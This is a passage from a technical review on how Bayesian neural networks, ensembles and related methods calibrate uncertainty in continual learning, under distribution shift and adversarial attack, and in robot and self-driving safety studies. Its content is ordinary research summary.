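Other Bayesian learners place distributions over something other than the weights. *NPCL* (2023) uses Gaussian distributions over internal variables, one shared by all tasks and one for each task. Like posterior meta-replay, it infers the task of each image by choosing the prediction with the lowest entropy. It also stores old examples. With 200 stored images on CIFAR-10, its ECE was 0.21, against 0.46 for replay and 0.30 for DER, an earlier version of DER++. With 500 stored images on CIFAR-100, its ECE was 0.20, against 0.65 for replay and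 0.25 for DER.

NPCL provides better evidence than the spiking network that some form of Bayesian uncertainty can help, because its results are averages over ten runs and its accuracy was close to DER's on both datasets. But NPCL also has separate output layers and many more adjustable parameters. A simpler method with a distribution over internal variables but without the task structure had an ECE of 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.54 on CIFAR-100, worse than DER on both. The task structure may therefore matter more than the distribution.

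*CLAP4CLIP* (2024) adapts CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by learning a distribution over text features for each task. It also uses replay. It reports that the underlying methods generally had lower ECE after the last task with its additions than without them. These additions include more than the distribution, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of uncertainty. The paper also reports a test of recognising images from future tasks in which only the distribution is removed. With hand-written text prompts, the AUC was 0.82 both with and without the distribution.

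| Experiment | Distribution over | Baseline | Tasks | ECE, Bayesian / baseline | Old tasks scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking networks, Split MNIST | Weights | EWC type, with stored examples | 5 | 0.36 / 0.39 | No |
| Spiking networks, camera digits | Weights | Non-Bayesian, with stored examples | 5 | Lower on average | Yes |
| NPCL, CIFAR-10 | Internal variables | DER | 5 | 0.21 / 0.30 | No |
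| NPCL, CIFAR-100 | Internal variables | DER | 10 | 0.20 / 0.25 | No |
| CLAP4CLIP, five image datasets | Text features | Underlying methods | 5 or 10 | Generally lower | No |

Every learner in the table stores old examples, so none of these experiments tests a system that has deleted its old data and has only its weight posterior to rely on. A weight posterior would be most valuable in that case.

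More recent work has done little to fill the gap. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) measures the ECE of a probabilistic adapter for language models, but averages it over six separate benchmarks instead of tracking it over a sequence of tasks. The main results for Bayesian continual learners are still usually accuracy and forgetting, as in *Revised Regularization for Efficient Continual Learning through Correlation-Based Parameter Update* (2024) and the earlier experiments by Ebrahimi and colleagues.

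### A comparison at equal memory

Judging claims of calibrated weight uncertainty requires an experiment that compares a weight posterior against the combination of replay and recalibration, with the same amount of memory for both. While VCL trains on a new task, it holds three values per weight beyond the new mean that an ordinary network would need: the old mean, the old standard deviation and the new standard deviation. For 500,000 weights at four bytes per number, these extra values take 6 MB, enough for about 1,950 uncompressed CIFAR images. This is nearly the 2,000 that T-CIL and MT-CC store for CIFAR-100.

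One learner would use those 6 MB for its posterior, and the other for old images, some for training and some for calibration. Both could fit a temperature on held-out data from the newest task. A third learner could divide the memory between a smaller posterior network and stored images, to test whether the two approaches work better together. The Bayesian learners should also predict with their mean weights alone, to separate the effect of averaging over sampled weights from that of variational training.

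Researchers would need to report both accuracy and ECE for every task after every stage of training, because a model that has forgotten its old tasks could still be calibrated if its confidence were always low. They would also need to choose λ, β or the starting σ without using held-out data from old tasks.

Where privacy rules forbid storing any images, the relevant baseline would be an ordinary network with a temperature fitted only on its newest task. That method leaves large calibration errors on old tasks, so a weight posterior would be useful if it gave more reliable confidence than a single temperature does, even if it did not match the best replay methods.

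## Weight uncertainty on inputs unlike the training data

A network can become miscalibrated without further training when fog, a new camera or a different hospital changes its inputs. A weight posterior might help, because weights drawn from it can disagree about inputs that the training data did not cover. Whether they disagree depends on the network, the prior and the approximation to the posterior. In some experiments, a more accurate posterior made predictions worse.

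### Why a posterior gives no guarantee

Calibration depends on the mix of inputs, as the pooled scores for old and new tasks showed. Suppose a classifier has 80% confidence on every photograph in a test set. Three quarters of the photographs were taken in daylight, where it is right 90% of the time, and the rest at dusk, where it is right 50% of the time. Overall it is right 80% of the time, so it is calibrated. If the proportions reverse in winter, its accuracy drops to 60% while its confidence stays at 80%.

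Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, correct for such changes by giving each old labelled example the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) is how common the input was in the old data and q(x) is how common it is now. Here dusk photographs get a weight of 3 and daylight ones a weight of 1/3, and the weighted accuracy on the old data comes out at the correct 60%. The method needs unlabelled examples of the new inputs, and it assumes that the right label for a given input has not changed. It also requires w to stay below some limit U. The guarantee weakens quickly as U grows, because it multiplies the error in telling old inputs from new ones by (1 + U)⁴, which is already 256 for U = 3. If the new inputs show a snowstorm and the old data contain no snow, p(x) is zero and no reweighting can help.

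On inputs unlike the training data, such as a snowstorm, the posterior's uncertainty depends on the network and the prior. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, show how the posterior can fail to be uncertain on such inputs. They use a model that contains only two functions, g and h, whose values differ at every input. Once the data have ruled out h, the posterior puts all its probability on g, so epistemic uncertainty is zero everywhere, including at inputs far from any data.

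That certainty is justified if g is the true function. But if the true function matches g only near the training data, the model will make wrong predictions elsewhere with the same certainty. The posterior gives this possibility no probability because the model contains no third function that agrees with g on the training data and differs from it elsewhere. A neural network contains far more functions, but its posterior still assigns probability only to those that the architecture and prior allow.

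### Corrupted images, shuffled adverts and unknown bacteria

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues made the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs and tested them on copies of the test set corrupted in 16 ways, such as blur and noise, each at five strengths. They also tested models on rotated and shifted MNIST digits, newsgroup posts, bacterial DNA, and online adverts in which they had replaced some categories with random ones.

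One method was the deep ensemble, which trains several ordinary networks from different random starting weights and averages their predictions. These predictions match on most training examples but may differ on other inputs. Another was dropout, which randomly switches off units during both training and testing, so repeated runs give different answers. The variational networks used mean-field Gaussians like those in VCL.

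The table gives quartiles of the ECE over the corrupted versions of each dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
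| Variational | 2.9% | 6.4% | 18.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Variational, last layer only | 5.8% | 13.5% | 27.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Every method became less accurate and worse calibrated as the corruption grew stronger. Good calibration on clean data did not predict good calibration under shift. In the lower quartile, where the shift did little damage, temperature scaling had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the ensemble, but in the upper quartile its ECE was much higher. A temperature fitted on clean images leaves the network overconfident if corruption reduces its accuracy without shrinking its logits to match.

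Variational networks had the lowest accuracy on clean MNIST digits but did much better than every other method on strongly shifted ones. Ovadia and colleagues warn that the ranking on MNIST does not carry over to other data. This matters here because much of the evidence on Bayesian continual learning comes from MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the variational network was no better than temperature scaling, although only one layer in each block had a weight distribution. On the advert data, the variational network trained so badly that Ovadia and colleagues left it out of their graphs. Using a weight distribution over the last layer alone improved calibration little or not at all.

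Doubling the width of a single network brought no improvement at moderate or strong shift, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from its total size. Five members gave most of the benefit. On the adverts, however, the ensemble had an upper-quartile ECE of 14.1%, worse than dropout (11.6%) and an ordinary network (13.5%). On a mix of known and unknown bacteria, even the ensemble was right on fewer than 65% of the sequences to which it gave at least 90% confidence.

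An ensemble of ten networks also needs ten times the memory of one network, while a mean-field posterior needs only twice as much. However, predictions from the variational image network were slower than the ensemble's, because Ovadia and colleagues averaged 128 draws of its weights. In continual learning, each ensemble member would also need its own protection or replay, because averaging does not prevent forgetting.

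### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods have not changed the ranking much. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise sleep stages from recordings of ordinary laboratory mice, then tested them on narcoleptic mice, mice from other laboratories and rats. These are natural shifts, in which the animals, equipment and human labelling can all change at once.

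They compared nine approximations to Bayesian averaging on two network designs, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU. One, SWAG, fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through late in training. MultiSWAG combines ten such Gaussians from different random starts. The table gives the NLL, for which lower is better, and the AUC for separating recordings of the unfamiliar animals from those of familiar ones.

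| Method | NLL, familiar mice (U-Sleep) | NLL, shifted data (U-Sleep) | NLL, shifted data (CNN-GRU) | AUC (U-Sleep) | AUC (CNN-GRU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.186 | 0.481 | 0.423 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.185 | 0.460 | 0.396 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 0.186 | 0.481 | 0.423 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Mean-field variational | 0.213 | 0.415 | 0.390 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
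| SWAG | 0.138 | 0.376 | 0.361 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.142 | 0.299 | 0.347 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.133 | 0.311 | 0.352 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The mean-field network had the worst NLL in the table on familiar mice, but it scored better than the ordinary network on shifted data. That improvement is smaller than the uncertainty in the ordinary network's score, so it may be due to chance. The last-layer Laplace approximation made no difference at the reported precision. The ensemble's gain is clearer, especially for U-Sleep, but part of it comes from better classification. Plots of confidence against accuracy showed that averaging often reduced overconfidence, though unevenly, and left some methods underconfident.

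Making ensembles more efficient can remove the disagreement between members that they rely on. BatchEnsemble's members share one set of weights, with only a small adjustment for each member. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that these members hardly disagreed, and that a true ensemble had better accuracy and calibration. Even the true ensemble had an expected calibration error of about 0.21 on the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

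Large pretrained models have the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests foundation models for satellite images under simulated cloud. Under heavy cloud, temperature scaling fitted on clear images left one model's ECE at 0.40. Training several output heads and averaging them helped only partly. A Gaussian process head, which places a distribution directly over functions, roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy. The experiment modelled uncertainty only in the small head, so it does not test a posterior over the large model's own weights. Language models may be worse calibrated to begin with, since *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that prolonged fine-tuning increased calibration error even without a shift.

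*Beyond Accuracy* concludes that corrections applied after training cannot really restore calibration under shift. That holds for a temperature fitted only on clean data, but in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) corrupted held-out images at several strengths and fitted a temperature at each one. For a new batch, they used the temperature from the corrupted set whose average confidence was closest to the batch's own. The type of corruption did not have to match the new batch's. In one example, a temperature fitted on pixelated images worked well for images stretched out of shape. A continual learner could do this for old tasks only if it had kept labelled images from them.

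Comparisons of calibration under dataset shift no longer routinely include Bayesian neural networks. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) leaves them out because it covers only methods that fit into the ordinary training of any network.

### How an accurate posterior can do harm

Mean-field posteriors are crude, so their mixed results might only reflect a poor approximation. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the slow but accurate sampler that Kessler and colleagues used for continual learning. In an earlier experiment that they set out to explain, an HMC-trained network beat an ordinarily trained one by about 5 percentage points on clean CIFAR-10 images. But on heavily pixelated images that people could still recognise,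 the HMC network's accuracy was only 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

They found the same pattern with smaller networks. On MNIST digits with added fog or changed brightness, one HMC network did no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, convolutional HMC networks trained on MNIST were almost 20 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary one.

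The corner pixel that is black in every training image explains much of this. The data cannot constrain its weight, so if the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior is exactly the prior. This is the correct Bayesian answer, and it does no harm until the model receives an input where that pixel is not black.

Suppose the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.1, the value Izmailov and colleagues used, and a corruption turns 100 such pixels fully white. Each draw of the weights then adds 100 random numbers to the input of every hidden unit. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1, which could easily outweigh the signal from the digit.

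Averaging over many draws does not remove this noise. In a linear model, shifts of +1 and −1 would cancel, so the noise would increase the uncertainty without changing the average prediction. But a typical hidden unit, called a ReLU, outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. If the unshifted input is 0.2, the two shifts give outputs of 1.2 and 0, which average 0.6, three times the original output. Such errors spread through the later layers and can change the answer.

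Ordinary training avoids this problem because its penalty on large weights pulls the unused weight to zero, the most probable value under the prior. The network then ignores the pixel, however bright it is. Even without the penalty, an unused weight stays at its starting value, which is usually small. When Izmailov and colleagues started training from larger random weights, the networks became less robust to most corruptions.

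Black pixels are the simplest case. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness, the data constrain the sum of their weights, but the difference keeps its prior spread. The same holds for any fixed linear relation among the inputs. Izmailov and colleagues checked this by adding noise to MNIST images along directions in which the training images hardly vary. This noise reduced the HMC network's accuracy but not the ordinary network's. Noise along the directions of greatest variation reduced both networks' accuracy about equally.

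### Why cruder methods escape

A deep ensemble averages networks that each set their unused weights near zero, so it shares their robustness. SWAG fits its Gaussian to weights visited during ordinary training, and dropout switches off units in a network trained much like an ordinary one, so neither method varies the weights as widely as the prior does along unused directions.

Mean-field networks only partly avoid this problem. Like HMC, they leave the weight of a black pixel at its prior variance. But suppose two pixels are always equal in the training data, each weight has a prior variance of 1, and the data constrain the sum of the weights with a curvature of 100. The exact posterior gives the difference between the weights a variance of 2. A mean-field Gaussian cannot give the sum a small variance and the difference a large one, so it narrows both weights, and the difference has a variance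 of about 0.02. Ignoring correlations also made the diagonal approximation in EWC overconfident about single weights, but here the overconfidence protects the network.

Izmailov and colleagues compared the three kinds of training on a fully connected network for MNIST:

| Training | Clean digits | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Brightness | Stripe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5% | 70.6% | 86.7% | 50.6% | 34.1% |
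| Mean-field variational | 97.9% | 62.5% | 82.2% | 68.9% | 47.7% |
| HMC | 98.2% | 43.2% | 82.1% | 22.3% | 34.8% |

The mean-field network is at least as accurate as HMC on all of these corruptions, and more accurate than ordinary training on two of them. Better results under shift are therefore weak evidence that a method approximates the true posterior more closely.

These results are accuracies, and a less accurate network could still be acceptable if its confidence fell when it was likely to be wrong. On CIFAR-10, the HMC networks had better average ECE and log-likelihood than ordinary networks. But they were much worse than deep ensembles on badly corrupted images, and they were worse than ordinary networks on both measures when pixelation or one kind of noise was at full strength. Izmailov and colleagues add that a good measure of uncertainty should not give high uncertainty for an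 image that is slightly noisy but clearly recognisable.

In continual learning, the wide variance that lets a weight learn a later task can also make predictions noisy before that training happens. On Permuted MNIST, a pixel that was black throughout the first task carries part of a digit in the second. Weight protection works because the posterior keeps a wide variance for that pixel's weight, which leaves it free to learn. But if the pixel becomes active before the network has had any training on it, the same variance adds noise to the prediction. BGD behaves slightly differently because an unused weight receives no gradient and keeps its random starting mean and its starting σ. The harm to the prediction then depends on how large the researcher made those two numbers.

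### Priors that follow the data

Izmailov and colleagues propose narrowing the prior in the directions that the training inputs do not use. For the weights w of the first layer, their EmpCov prior is a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance

αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small constant. A pixel that never varies has no variance in Σ, so its weight gets a prior variance of only ε and stays close to zero in every draw.

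On noisy MNIST digits, the EmpCov prior raised the accuracy of a convolutional HMC network from 33% to 58%. On CIFAR-10, it matched deep ensembles on log-likelihood and ECE. It helped little with fog and brightness changes on MNIST, which shift the average value of the whole image. A second prior, which favours filters whose weights sum to zero, helped there because such filters give the same output when the same amount is added to every pixel. Neither prior solves the problem completely. With EmpCov, the CIFAR-10 network still did worse than an ordinarily trained one on images with altered contrast.

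The prior also suits a fixed dataset better than a sequence of tasks. A learner that computed Σ from its first task would hold the weights of black pixels near zero with a very small variance, so the network would be slow to learn from those pixels if the second task used them. Recomputing Σ for each task would avoid this, but the prior would then change between tasks.

### Do Bayesian networks detect unfamiliar inputs by nature?

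The disagreement between draws that makes the black pixel harmful might also help detect new inputs. D'Angelo and Henning question whether this works in general. They study infinitely wide networks to keep approximation errors out of the argument. With a suitable prior, such a network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, which allows exact inference when the outputs are continuous numbers.

A Gaussian process depends on a kernel k(x, x′), which states how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. After one noise-free observation at x, the remaining variance at a new input x* is

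k(x*, x*) − k(x*, x)² / k(x, x)

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−d²/2l²), depends only on the distance d between the inputs and a length scale l. The remaining variance is then 1 − exp(−d²/l²), so uncertainty grows with distance from the data, as detecting unfamiliar inputs requires. The variance is 0 at the observed point, 0.63 at a distance of l and more than 0.999 at 3l.

Common network designs have other kernels. In a network of ReLU units without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, whatever the weights. Once the data fix the output for x, they also fix it for 2x and 100x, so the formula gives a remaining variance of exactly zero for both. A training image made a hundred times brighter would therefore raise no epistemic uncertainty, even if nothing in the data were that bright. Biases make the effect less extreme, but D'Angelo and Henning find that the uncertainties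 from several common designs still do not follow the distribution of the training data. Finite networks sampled with HMC behaved in much the same way.

Networks with cosine or RBF units have kernels much closer to the RBF kernel, so their uncertainty can rise away from the training data. But D'Angelo and Henning argue that high uncertainty away from the data conflicts with good generalisation, so the best prior for one may be poor for the other. For example, a prior that assumes daily cycles would let a model predict next month's electricity demand from a week of data, but the model would also be confident about dates far from any it had seen.

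Weight distributions often improve detection of inputs unlike the training data in practice, as MESU and BiMU show, and most of the averaging methods in the sleep experiment raised the AUC. These results are consistent with the theory, which is only that Bayesian inference does not automatically provide such detection. BiMU also supports the theory, since its AUC fell sharply when only the activation function changed.

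In the sleep experiment, the mean-field networks detected unfamiliar recordings no better than ordinary networks did. The highest AUC, 0.88, came from Spindle, an older sleep-scoring program with no weight distribution. Spindle ranked the recordings best, but its probabilities were poor, with an NLL of 0.676 on the shifted data, much worse than that of any method in the table.

### Gaps between clusters of data

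Unfamiliar inputs can fall in a gap within the training data as well as far outside it. For example, a robot trained only at noon and midnight may first operate at dusk after deployment. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that some mean-field networks cannot become much more uncertain in such a gap.

The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and a mean-field Gaussian over the weights. Take two inputs p and q on opposite sides of the origin, with the line between them passing through it. For any point r on that line that is closer to the origin than both, the variance of the network's output satisfies

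Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both p and q, it can be at most about 0.14 between them, no matter how far apart they are. This limit comes from the shape of the distribution, so no prior or training method can remove it. It also applies to a diagonal Laplace approximation, the kind that EWC uses.

Much of the proof depends on the approximation leaving out correlations between weights. With the first layer held fixed, the output variance is a sum over hidden units of the variance of each unit's outgoing weight times the square of its activity. Each term is convex along any line between two inputs, so the sum is too, and the variance between the inputs cannot be higher than at both of them. Correlations between the weights would add negative terms, which could lower the variance at the data and leave it high in between. When Foong and colleagues trained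 the same kind of network with HMC on two clusters of points, its uncertainty rose between them, so the limitation comes from the approximation rather than the network.

Foong and colleagues also prove that with two hidden layers, some mean-field Gaussian can approximate any continuous mean and variance arbitrarily closely. They doubt that training finds it, because their deeper variational networks often remained overconfident in the gap between clusters of training data. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) is more optimistic and shows a three-layer mean-field network whose uncertainty clearly rises between clusters, though less than with HMC. Farquhar's thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, adds that the experiment involved searching temperatures from 0.1 to 100 for the right balance between prior and data. The example shows that deep mean-field networks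 can express this uncertainty, but someone who did not know where the gap was would have trouble choosing the temperature.

Another option is to use a different approximation. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a linearised Laplace method, which treats the network as a linear function of its weights near the trained solution, estimated uncertainty in the gap between regions of training data far better than mean-field training did. However, the Laplace method is less scalable. The paper also notes that the usual random split into training and test data barely tests for this problem, because few test points fall in a gap.

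In a sequence of tasks, the training inputs form a separate cluster for each task. The tests with clothing images measure uncertainty far from all of these clusters. An input halfway between the clusters of two old tasks would be a harder test of a mean-field learner, especially one with a single hidden layer.

### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Unlike fog or camera noise, an attacker's changes to an image can target a network's weaknesses. Very small changes, often invisible to people, can make an ordinary network misclassify the image. Early experiments suggested that Bayesian networks could help detect these attacks. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (2017) found that these networks were vulnerable too, but that their uncertainty rose with the strength of the attack, and proposed using that uncertainty as an alarm.

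Robustness also has theoretical support. Izmailov and colleagues cite a proof that Bayesian networks resist attacks based on the network's gradients, in the limit of infinite data and very large networks. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) collects experiments that also suggest robustness, but it notes that suitably designed attacks have easily fooled alarms based on uncertainty.

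Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested the claim directly in *Attacking Bayes* by attacking networks trained with leading approximate methods and with HMC. Relatively simple attacks succeeded against both the predicted labels and the use of uncertainty to detect manipulated or unfamiliar inputs. They also traced several earlier claims of natural robustness to conceptual and experimental errors. The failure of HMC matters most because it suggests that a better approximation of the same posterior would not have helped.

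An uncertainty check that works on random corruption can easily fail against a deliberate attack. If one altered image in a million produces a confident wrong answer, a test on random alterations will almost never include it, but an attacker will search for it. An attacker who knows that the system checks its uncertainty will look for images that produce both a wrong answer and low uncertainty.

The more promising response is to train explicitly for robustness. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) changes the likelihood so that it is high only for weights whose predictions remain accurate under small changes to the input. This made it possible to prove, for some inputs, that no such change would alter the network's answer. The proofs depend on the robust likelihood, so they would not extend to a posterior that a learner keeps only to protect old tasks.

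## Evidence from robots and other safety-critical systems

Foster and Brintrup connect their work to safety in two sentences. The abstract calls BAdam's calibrated uncertainty "important for safe real-world deployment", and the introduction says that its predecessor, BGD, has calibrated uncertainties that are valuable "in safety-critical applications such as robotics". The second sentence cites *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, a 2022 tutorial for deep learning users by Laurent Jospin and colleagues. A general tutorial can explain why a robot would benefit from calibrated uncertainty, but showing that BGD or BAdam provides it would require measurements on those methods.

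The experiments with BAdam measure accuracy, speed of learning, and the means and standard deviations of the weights. They don't measure calibration error, use a robot or count accidents. The "gradual" tests imitate some of a robot's working conditions, but their results are also accuracies.

Similar claims for other Bayesian continual learners have somewhat better support. MESU's uncertainty separated unfamiliar images from familiar ones, BiMU's uncertainty helped select which images it learned from, and the Bayesian spiking networks had a slightly lower calibration error than their baseline. But none of these learners controlled a machine, so evidence that uncertainty makes machines safer has to come from other studies.

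### How uncertainty could prevent a crash

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) makes the best case for the claim. A self-driving car usually runs a chain of programs. One recognises objects, the next predicts where they will go, and a third plans how to drive. If the first program passes on only its most likely answer, the later programs can't take its uncertainty into account. McAllister and colleagues cite a fatal crash in which an assisted-driving system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky and passed the error on to its motion planner.

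One proposal for self-driving cars is that every program pass probabilities to the next, using Bayesian neural networks to supply them. In a hypothetical example, a car approaches a junction where an oncoming car is about to turn across its path. The vision program detects the other car but misses its indicator and the turning lane it is in. If the planning program receives only the prediction "going straight", the car drives on, but if it also receives the probability of a turn, it can slow the car down.

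Suppose, for illustration, that a crash is as bad as 1,000 unnecessary stops, so the planner should brake whenever the probability of a crash exceeds 0.1%. If the vision program estimates a 5% chance that the other car will turn and cause a crash, driving on has an expected harm equal to 50 unnecessary stops, and braking is clearly better. If the program is overconfident and outputs 0.05% instead, the planner drives on, even if the program ranked this car as more dangerous than almost every other car on the road. Because the threshold is set by the relative harm of crashes and stops, the planner needs calibrated probabilities and not just a correct ranking.

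The car could also respond to uncertainty by asking its passenger to take over or by moving to where it can see better. McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that approximate posteriors can understate uncertainty, and that errors from several approximations could add up along the chain. They also acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether engineers should work on better uncertainty estimates or on better models.

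They ask for calibration plots for the separate programs, and for outcomes such as crashes, comfort and journey efficiency for the whole vehicle. Crashes alone would be a poor measure, because a car designed only to avoid them would never move.

### Learning to avoid collisions

A robot that learns from its own collisions has an obvious use for uncertainty, since it can drive slowly until it knows what it is doing. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, tested this on a quadrotor drone and a one-tenth-scale model car. The robot predicted from a camera image whether a planned movement would end in a collision. It used an ensemble of networks, each trained on a different random sample of the data, and applied dropout to get further predictions. The estimate that guided its movements was

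P = L(m + λs)

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the networks' raw outputs, λ sets the degree of caution, and L is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The planner multiplied P by the square of the speed, so a doubtful movement was acceptable if it was slow.

For example, an average output of −4 corresponds to a collision probability of 1.8%. With λ = 2, the estimate rises to 4.7% if s is 0.5, and to 50% if s is 2. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, so even if the average prediction were calibrated, the estimate used to control the robot would overstate the collision risk.

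In simulation, taking uncertainty into account lowered the speed of crashes during training, although too large a λ made the drone slow to learn its task. To test whether the drone was safer only because it was more cautious overall, Kahn and colleagues replaced λs with a constant, which adds the same caution everywhere. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety, and a constant of 100 made the drone safer but much worse at its task. Raising the penalty for a collision did not make training safer either. These results are good evidence that the disagreement between networks was informative about particular situations.

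The results on real machines are similar but less conclusive. A drone flying around a single obstacle had substantially fewer collisions with λ = 2 than with λ = 0, especially at higher speeds, but it took longer to approach its target speed. A human pilot stepped in before imminent crashes, and these were counted as collisions. The cautious version of the model car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than the ordinary version, but each setting had only two complete training runs, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. After training, both versions completed almost 70% of their drives without a collision, so the benefit was limited to safer training.

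Kahn and colleagues write that success depends strongly on the accuracy of the uncertainty estimates, but they did not measure calibration. Their robots also did not have to cope with forgetting, because after each round the program retrained the networks on all the data collected so far.

Avoiding pedestrians is harder because they move. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, simulated a vehicle that chose among 11 headings by minimising

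200 × variance + 25 × mean + 2 × time to goal

where the mean and variance are those of 100 collision predictions, 20 from each of five networks. Suppose two headings take equally long. One has a predicted collision risk of 10% with no disagreement, which costs 2.5. The other has a risk of 5% with a variance of 0.02, which costs 1.25 + 4 = 5.25. The vehicle takes the first, even though its average predicted risk is twice as high.

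The baseline was the same vehicle with no penalty on variance. The two did about equally well under the conditions they had trained in. Lütjens and colleagues then disturbed the vehicle's observations in four ways that it had not met in training:

| Test condition | Average uncertainty | Collisions compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.36 | Similar |
| Noise added to position and velocity | 0.82 | Fewer |
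| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| A fifth of observations missing | 1.93 | Similar |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

Missing observations raised the uncertainty more than noise did, but they brought no reduction in collisions. An alarm can be right that something is unusual without pointing to a safer action. (The baseline did take longer to reach its goal in this condition.)

Lütjens and colleagues also ran a test closer to the danger that motivated their work. They trained the vehicle among simulated pedestrians who cooperate to avoid a collision, then tested it among pedestrians who do not. Uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that uncooperative pedestrians may not have looked new to the networks, because cooperative ones also walk in a straight line while far away, or that dropout's known overconfidence may explain the result. Either way, the result counts against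 their description of a policy that "knows what it does not know". They list accurately calibrated uncertainty as future work.

### Self-driving cars in simulation

Among the driving studies, *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) used the kind of uncertainty closest to a continual learner's. Its networks steered a car in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, and had a distribution over the weights of their last few layers. The study compared HMC, a mean-field Gaussian and dropout as ways to approximate that distribution.

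The car measured its confidence by sampling many sets of weights and calculating the share that gave a steering angle close to the one it had chosen. Below 70% agreement, it slowed down and alerted the driver. Below 60%, it braked and handed over control. It also slowed down when agreement was high but epistemic uncertainty exceeded a set level.

The "statistical guarantees" in the title concern the number of draws. To estimate a proportion to within θ, with a probability of at most γ of a larger error, it is enough to have

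n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

With 738 draws, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. But it covers only the error from using a limited number of draws. If the posterior is overconfident, 738 draws will give a precise estimate of the wrong confidence. The bound is more useful for estimating the proportion of simulated drives that end safely, though that guarantee doesn't extend to real roads.

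In the main test, the car approached a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead. In unfamiliar conditions, the warnings raised the estimated probability of a safe drive from 0.00 to 0.90, with a margin of 0.05. In familiar conditions, the car was always safe and never handed over control, so it had not simply learned to stop everywhere. The improvement in unfamiliar conditions is large, but the baseline was the same controller without warnings. Michelmore and colleagues did not test whether an ordinary network could give equally good warnings from its output probabilities. They also chose the thresholds after seeing the uncertainty spike in earlier simulated runs, and they did not report a calibration error.

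A second experiment tested the steering without the warnings. The networks learned to drive through a roundabout at noon in clear weather and were then tested in other weather. Across all conditions, the car stayed within its safety boundaries in 91% of drives with the mean-field posterior, 77% with HMC and 58% with dropout. Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training conditions, but it failed badly in rain. HMC left the safe area more often than the mean-field posterior partly because its predictions varied widely. This fits Izmailov and colleagues' finding that a more faithful posterior can do worse when inputs change.

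Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, used disagreement within an ensemble of networks to choose the route instead of only to raise an alarm. They trained each network to estimate how likely an expert would be to drive along a given path. Suppose three networks give one path log-likelihoods of −1, −2 and −20, and another path −4, −5 and −4. The first path has the highest single score but also the lowest. A planner that ranks paths by their worst score chooses the second path, and so does one that ranks them by their average score.

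They trained all the planners in one simulated town and tested them on roads unlike any in it. The table gives the share of journeys completed without an infraction.

| Planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Ensemble, best score | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

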